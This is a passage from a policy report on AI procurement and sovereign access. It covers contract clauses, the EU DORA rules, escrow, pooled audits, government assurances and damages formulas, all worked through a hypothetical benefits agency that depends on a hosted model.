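| Use after the contract ends | No right to the base model | No right to the base model | Rights over data sets, but no general right to a working copy |

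The EU clauses give a better audit right than the GSA clause, which is more useful for testing and replacements. The EU clauses leave liability, payment and governing law to the rest of the contract, so an agency that attached them to a vendor's standard terms could still face the vendor's liability cap.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends copying the GSA clause's structure into other contracts but warns that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access to a replacement model. With 30 days, the benefits agency could complete the month of parallel running described earlier. With 15, it would have about eleven working days and could compare roughly 11,000 files instead of 21,000. The March draft did not define "minor version", so the agency should define the term in its own contract.

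Because the seven-day notice period starts only when the contractor identifies the change, it would have helped little during Anthropic's faults of August 2025.

Buying through a reseller weakens the GSA clause further. If the developer retires a model, the reseller has five business days to pass on the notice, and must then make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. Anthropic announced on 30 September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. A reseller's customer could have received that notice as late as 7 October, 54 days before the retirement.

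The developer might not be bound by the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. Anthropic does not see customers' requests on Amazon's Bedrock by default, so it might not count as such a subcontractor. Amazon would still have to comply.

When a contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and any model weights it fine-tuned for the government, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that has paid for fine-tuning should ask for a copy of the weights before the contract ends, though it would still need a licence to the base model to use them.

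### Rules for banks

Financial regulators have obtained stronger terms by forbidding banks to sign contracts without them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".

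The contract must also set a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the firm moves to another provider or brings the work in-house. The firm must document and test an exit plan. If a vendor refuses these terms, no EU bank can lawfully use it for a critical function. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division therefore offer contract addenda written for DORA, and a small bank gets much the same text as a large one.

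DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important providers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the three big American cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company on the list withholds information or obstructs an investigation, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about $50 million, whereas the benefits agency could recover at most $12,500 for an ordinary breach of standard terms.

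European supervisors can inspect a site in the United States only if the company consents and the American authorities have been notified and have not objected. A transition period would also give little protection against an export order like the one in June 2026, because the provider could not lawfully continue the service.

In 2023 the Reserve Bank of India told banks and other regulated firms to obtain the source code of critical applications from their vendors. If they could not, they had to arrange escrow or other adequate protection against the vendor's default. A regulator adapting this rule to AI would need to cover model weights as well as source code. It could accept a tested open-weight substitute as adequate protection, so that vendors would not have to deposit their most dangerous models.

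A government could write similar rules for its public services and limit them to services where a week's failure would seriously harm people. The rules would then cover the benefits agency's queues, but not a tool for drafting press releases.

### Pooled audits and certificates

DORA's detailed rules allow customers of the same provider to audit it together. The customers agree on a list of controls, appoint a joint team from their own auditors or an outside firm, and negotiate dates and access with the provider. The team reviews documents, interviews staff and visits sites. Each customer receives the findings and must decide what they mean for its own service.

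Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, started one such group, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, in 2017. The group has since audited Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division for European banks and insurers. A joint audit saves the provider from hosting dozens of separate visits, which gives the group leverage to ask for more access.

These audits mainly examine security and other operating controls. A group of public bodies buying AI would have to add the checks discussed earlier, such as comparing the weights in service with the weights an auditor tested. Agreeing on the scope could be slow because a benefits agency, a tax office and a hospital worry about different mistakes. The group could avoid this delay by limiting the audit to the shared model and serving stack.

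DORA's rules also let a firm use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but the firm may not rely on them alone indefinitely for a critical function. It must check that the reports are current and cover the systems it uses, and it must keep the right to request a wider audit scope and to carry out its own audit. The benefits agency could treat a vendor's SOC 2 report the same way.

### Trading something for access

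Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that most states should import leading models under long-term framework agreements with their developers. These agreements would cover the government's use and set minimum guarantees for the country's companies. Leicht considers access through ordinary business accounts too unreliable, because the precise terms are usually unenforceable and vendors keep changing their prices and products.

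Such an agreement has to deal with three dangers. The vendor may raise its prices, and the state's best defence is software that can switch to a competitor. The vendor may also ration access when it is short of computing power, so it helps to have suppliers in several places. Leicht does not think a state can fully protect itself against the third danger, a complete cutoff, but it can keep its most sensitive systems on its own machines and support a developer in an allied country. A doubled price would cost the benefits agency another $12,500 a year, which it could easily afford. Rationing or a cutoff would cause much more harm.

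An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that in return for stronger terms, states could build data centres with AI companies, invest in the companies after they go public, use more of their products or support American foreign policy. The essay argues that data centres abroad would also give the companies more leverage in disputes with the US government.

A local data centre gives the buyer state some leverage because the vendor would lose future income by leaving. But the export order of June 2026 applied to the model wherever it ran, so a local data centre would not have kept Claude Fable 5 available. The agreement should therefore let the state use the machines for another model if the vendor stops serving the promised one. Investing in the vendor offers less protection, since a shareholder cannot make an American company disobey American law.

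Forethought argues that using more AI makes a country more expensive for vendors to cut off, but it also makes a cutoff more damaging for the country. If every benefits office sorts its files with the same hosted model and has no substitute, a cutoff that loses the vendor a customer also stops a public service.

Forethought's more extreme proposals include threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Much later, allies might demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The essay is about states facing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Forethought accepts that the threat over chips is well outside normal politics. Neither threat would be credible in a dispute over a benefits agency's queues.

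Chatham House, the British think tank, recommends agreements that state each side's obligations and access, and when either may suspend the arrangement. It cites the United Arab Emirates as a state that used its money, energy and location to obtain favourable terms. But closer partnership with one power can shut a country out of a rival's markets, and a junior partner has little protection if the larger one changes its priorities. Chatham House therefore advises states to keep enough technical staff to test foreign systems, and enough alternatives to be able to leave a partnership.

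### Assurances between governments

A vendor cannot promise that its own government will never intervene, so some assurances have to come from that government. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest copying arrangements for security of supply in energy and defence. They want producer states to publish their criteria for restricting models, consult allies beforehand, exempt certain allied users and provide remedies.

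Published criteria would let the benefits agency choose a model less likely to face restrictions. If the US government restricted only models that score above a certain level on tests of cyberattack ability, for example, the agency could buy one that scores below that level. Consultation would give the agency time to start its fallback. It would not have had that time in June 2026.

An exemption could name a service or an organisation. Woodward and Rogoyski propose schemes that preserve access for allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders, even when other users lose it. The vendor would need to verify these customers in advance and be able to serve them separately, or it might again have to switch the model off for everyone.

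Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, describe a case with no standing exemption. On 2 June Anthropic opened its restricted cybersecurity programme to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the American order barred them from it.

Remedies are the hardest terms to obtain. The US Department of Defense has security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, under which each side agrees to help the other obtain priority deliveries of defence goods. These arrangements are not legally binding. A guarantee in a trade treaty would be binding, but such treaties usually contain a national security exception, which the US government would probably invoke.

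Woodward and Rogoyski accept that "assurances are never fully credible". They think the problem is worse for AI than for satellite navigation, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. An assurance would still help if it delayed an order. Even a promise of ten days' consultation would give the agency time to test its stored open-weight model on current files.

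### Raising the cost of a breach or preventing it

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It distinguishes "tying hands" from a "foreclosure guarantee". A country ties its hands when it accepts that breaking a promise will harm it later, for example by damaging its reputation. A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden action extremely difficult or impossible.

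Most of the rights discussed so far restrict what the vendor is allowed to do. A vendor that has promised not to change a pinned version can still change it, though it may have to pay damages or may lose a customer. It cannot change a version that runs on a disconnected installation.

| Right or promise | Effect on the vendor or its government | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Raises the cost of a breach by making it easier to discover | The auditor may miss it |
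| Pinned version on the vendor's servers | Raises the cost of changing the weights | The vendor can change them anyway |
| Attestation checked by the agency's software | Prevents the agency from sending files to an unapproved configuration | Someone may forge the report, and the vendor can still stop the service |
| Escrow held abroad | Raises the cost of stopping the service | An export order can block release |
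| Escrow and keys held in the buyer's country by a domestic agent | Comes close to preventing a lasting cutoff | The agent may obey a foreign order |
| Local copy with an expiring licence | Prevents remote changes, but only delays a cutoff | The vendor may refuse to renew |
| Local copy with a permanent key | Prevents remote changes and cutoffs | The machines will eventually fail |
| Stored open-weight model | Prevents withdrawal of that copy | It may perform worse or contain hidden behaviour |
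| Assurance from the home government | Raises the diplomatic cost of an order | A new government may break it |

A penalty works only if it exceeds what the other side gains by breaking its promise. This is one reason Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would restrain a country with an overwhelming advantage. Likewise, on a much smaller scale, damages of $12,500 might discourage a vendor from changing a filter for convenience, but would not persuade its executives to risk criminal penalties for defying an export order.

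Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest point out that a sincere promise may become worthless once the officials who made it are replaced. A four-year contract can easily outlast the government that gave an assurance, or the company executives who wanted the state's business.

A vendor deciding whether to keep its promise will consider only the future income and property it would lose by breaking it. If it has already spent $1 billion on a local data centre, that expense gives it no reason to keep the promise, because doing so would not recover the money. This supports giving the buyer state a right to take over the machines, so that the vendor has something to lose at the time of the breach.

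Patell and Guest also discuss assets that a country places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its commitment. Public bodies already use something similar, a bank guarantee that pays them if a contractor fails to perform. The agency could ask for a guarantee from a bank in its own country, payable if the service stops for ten days. The bank could pay even while an order prevented the vendor from serving the model. The money would cover temporary staff but wouldn't restore the service.

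### Proof, damages and the threat to leave

Suppose the benefits agency has obtained the configuration clause described earlier, and then notices that more files are changing queue. It reruns its 2,000 reference files. About ten normally change queue between runs by chance, and under the contract, 30 changes are a reason to investigate. If the files vary independently, 30 changes is more than six standard deviations above the usual ten, so chance is very unlikely to be the cause.

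The contract may permit the change, so the result does not prove a breach. The contract should therefore require the vendor to produce its change log within five working days of such a result, and let an arbitrator presume a breach if the vendor does not. The agency will have to reveal some test files to prove its case, so it should keep others secret for the retest.

If the agency bought from Anthropic on standard terms, the dispute would go to an arbitrator in Dublin. The agency might prefer its own courts, but their judgment would be useful only if the vendor had assets in that country or courts elsewhere would enforce it. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. No treaty on enforcing court judgments is as widely adopted. If the contract allowed it to sue at home, an agency in the EU could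 also get a judgment there and enforce it against the vendor's Irish subsidiary.

Full arbitration often takes more than a year, but several arbitration institutions offer an emergency arbitrator, who typically decides on temporary measures in about two weeks. That might be fast enough to stop a vendor from retiring a version early. For technical disputes, the parties could appoint an independent expert in advance and require a decision within two working days. The vendor should also have to keep serving the agency until the dispute ends, as OpenAI must under its federal contract.

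While an export order is in force, no arbitrator can restore the service, so the agency should use arbitration to recover money and rely on its fallback to keep working.

The contract needs a formula for damages. Sorting a file by hand takes fifteen minutes at $30 an hour, which comes to $7.50, or 150 times the model's price per file. The contract could set this amount as compensation for each file the service wrongly refuses. Irish courts can refuse to enforce a fixed payment that works as a penalty, so the agency should keep the timesheets that show how it estimated its loss.

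A complete outage would cost the benefits agency $7,500 each working day. The June 2026 interruption included twelve working days, so it would have cost the agency $90,000 if it had used the withdrawn model. The standard cap of $12,500 would have covered less than two days. If the government ends an order for cause, the GSA clause also caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value, which is $3,125 for a year's service to the agency.

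Threatening to terminate the contract gives the agency little leverage if it has no substitute model ready. If installing and testing another model took 42 working days, the agency would spend $315,000 on manual sorting in that time, while the vendor would lose a customer worth $12,500 a year. The government's right under the GSA clause to suspend use at any time has the same weakness.

A tested open-weight fallback changes this. If the substitute made mistakes on 20 more files a day, and staff caught and corrected each in fifteen minutes, the corrections would cost an extra $150 a day. The agency could use the fallback for those 42 days for $6,300, excluding the machines, and then decide whether to return to the vendor. Every other remedy becomes more useful, because the agency no longer has to accept a poor settlement to keep processing files.

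The agency should also have remedies short of ending the contract. The vendor could restore the previous configuration, sort the affected files again without charge, or keep the old version available for longer. EU procurement law also allows public buyers to exclude a company from future contracts for up to three years if significant failures in an earlier public contract led to early termination, damages or a similar sanction. A vendor may care more about a ministry's next large contract than about everything the benefits agency pays it.

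### The problem of leverage

Small states may have too little to offer vendors for any of this to work. Even the US government, buying from its own country's companies, settled for "reasonable efforts" on replacements and dropped its ban on refusals. The United Arab Emirates could offer large investments and abundant energy. A state without either may get nothing better than the vendor's standard contract.

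The usual proposal for getting stronger terms is for states to pool their purchases. A hundred agencies the size of the benefits agency would together spend $1.25 million a year, which is still modest for a leading developer but might justify a separate configuration and an annual audit. Chatham House recommends that states buy computing power jointly and align their procurement rules so that vendors face the same demands in every member country. Common rules may be more effective than joint buying, because DORA applies to banks whether or not they buy together, and a vendor that refuses its terms risks losing a whole sector in 27 countries.

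Joint buying would raise the liability cap to $1.25 million, enough to compensate one agency for a long failure. But if a cutoff hit all hundred agencies, their combined cost would be $750,000 a day, and the cap would still cover less than two days. A single contract also means the supplier's home government could affect every agency by restricting one service. The group could reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier under a different government.

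A member may also leave the group if a vendor or its government offers it early access to a new model in return for accepting weaker terms. The remaining members then have less bargaining power. Chatham House thinks pooling works best when states face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. It notes that most EU members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies and leading models, despite the EU's common institutions.

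Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want a group of medium-sized economies to build its own leading models. Members would have guaranteed access and a say in how developers trained and tested them. New methods let data centres in different countries train the same model together, but nobody has demonstrated the most promising ones at the scale of the largest models. Europe also has only about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, so such a partnership could not help the benefits agency soon.

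A smaller group could start with steps that do not require the vendor's agreement. Members could share the cost of testing an open-weight model, store its weights in two countries and reserve machines to run it. They could also publish one set of contract terms and agree that their critical services would not accept weaker ones. If a vendor still refused those terms, the group would at least have the open-weight model as a substitute.
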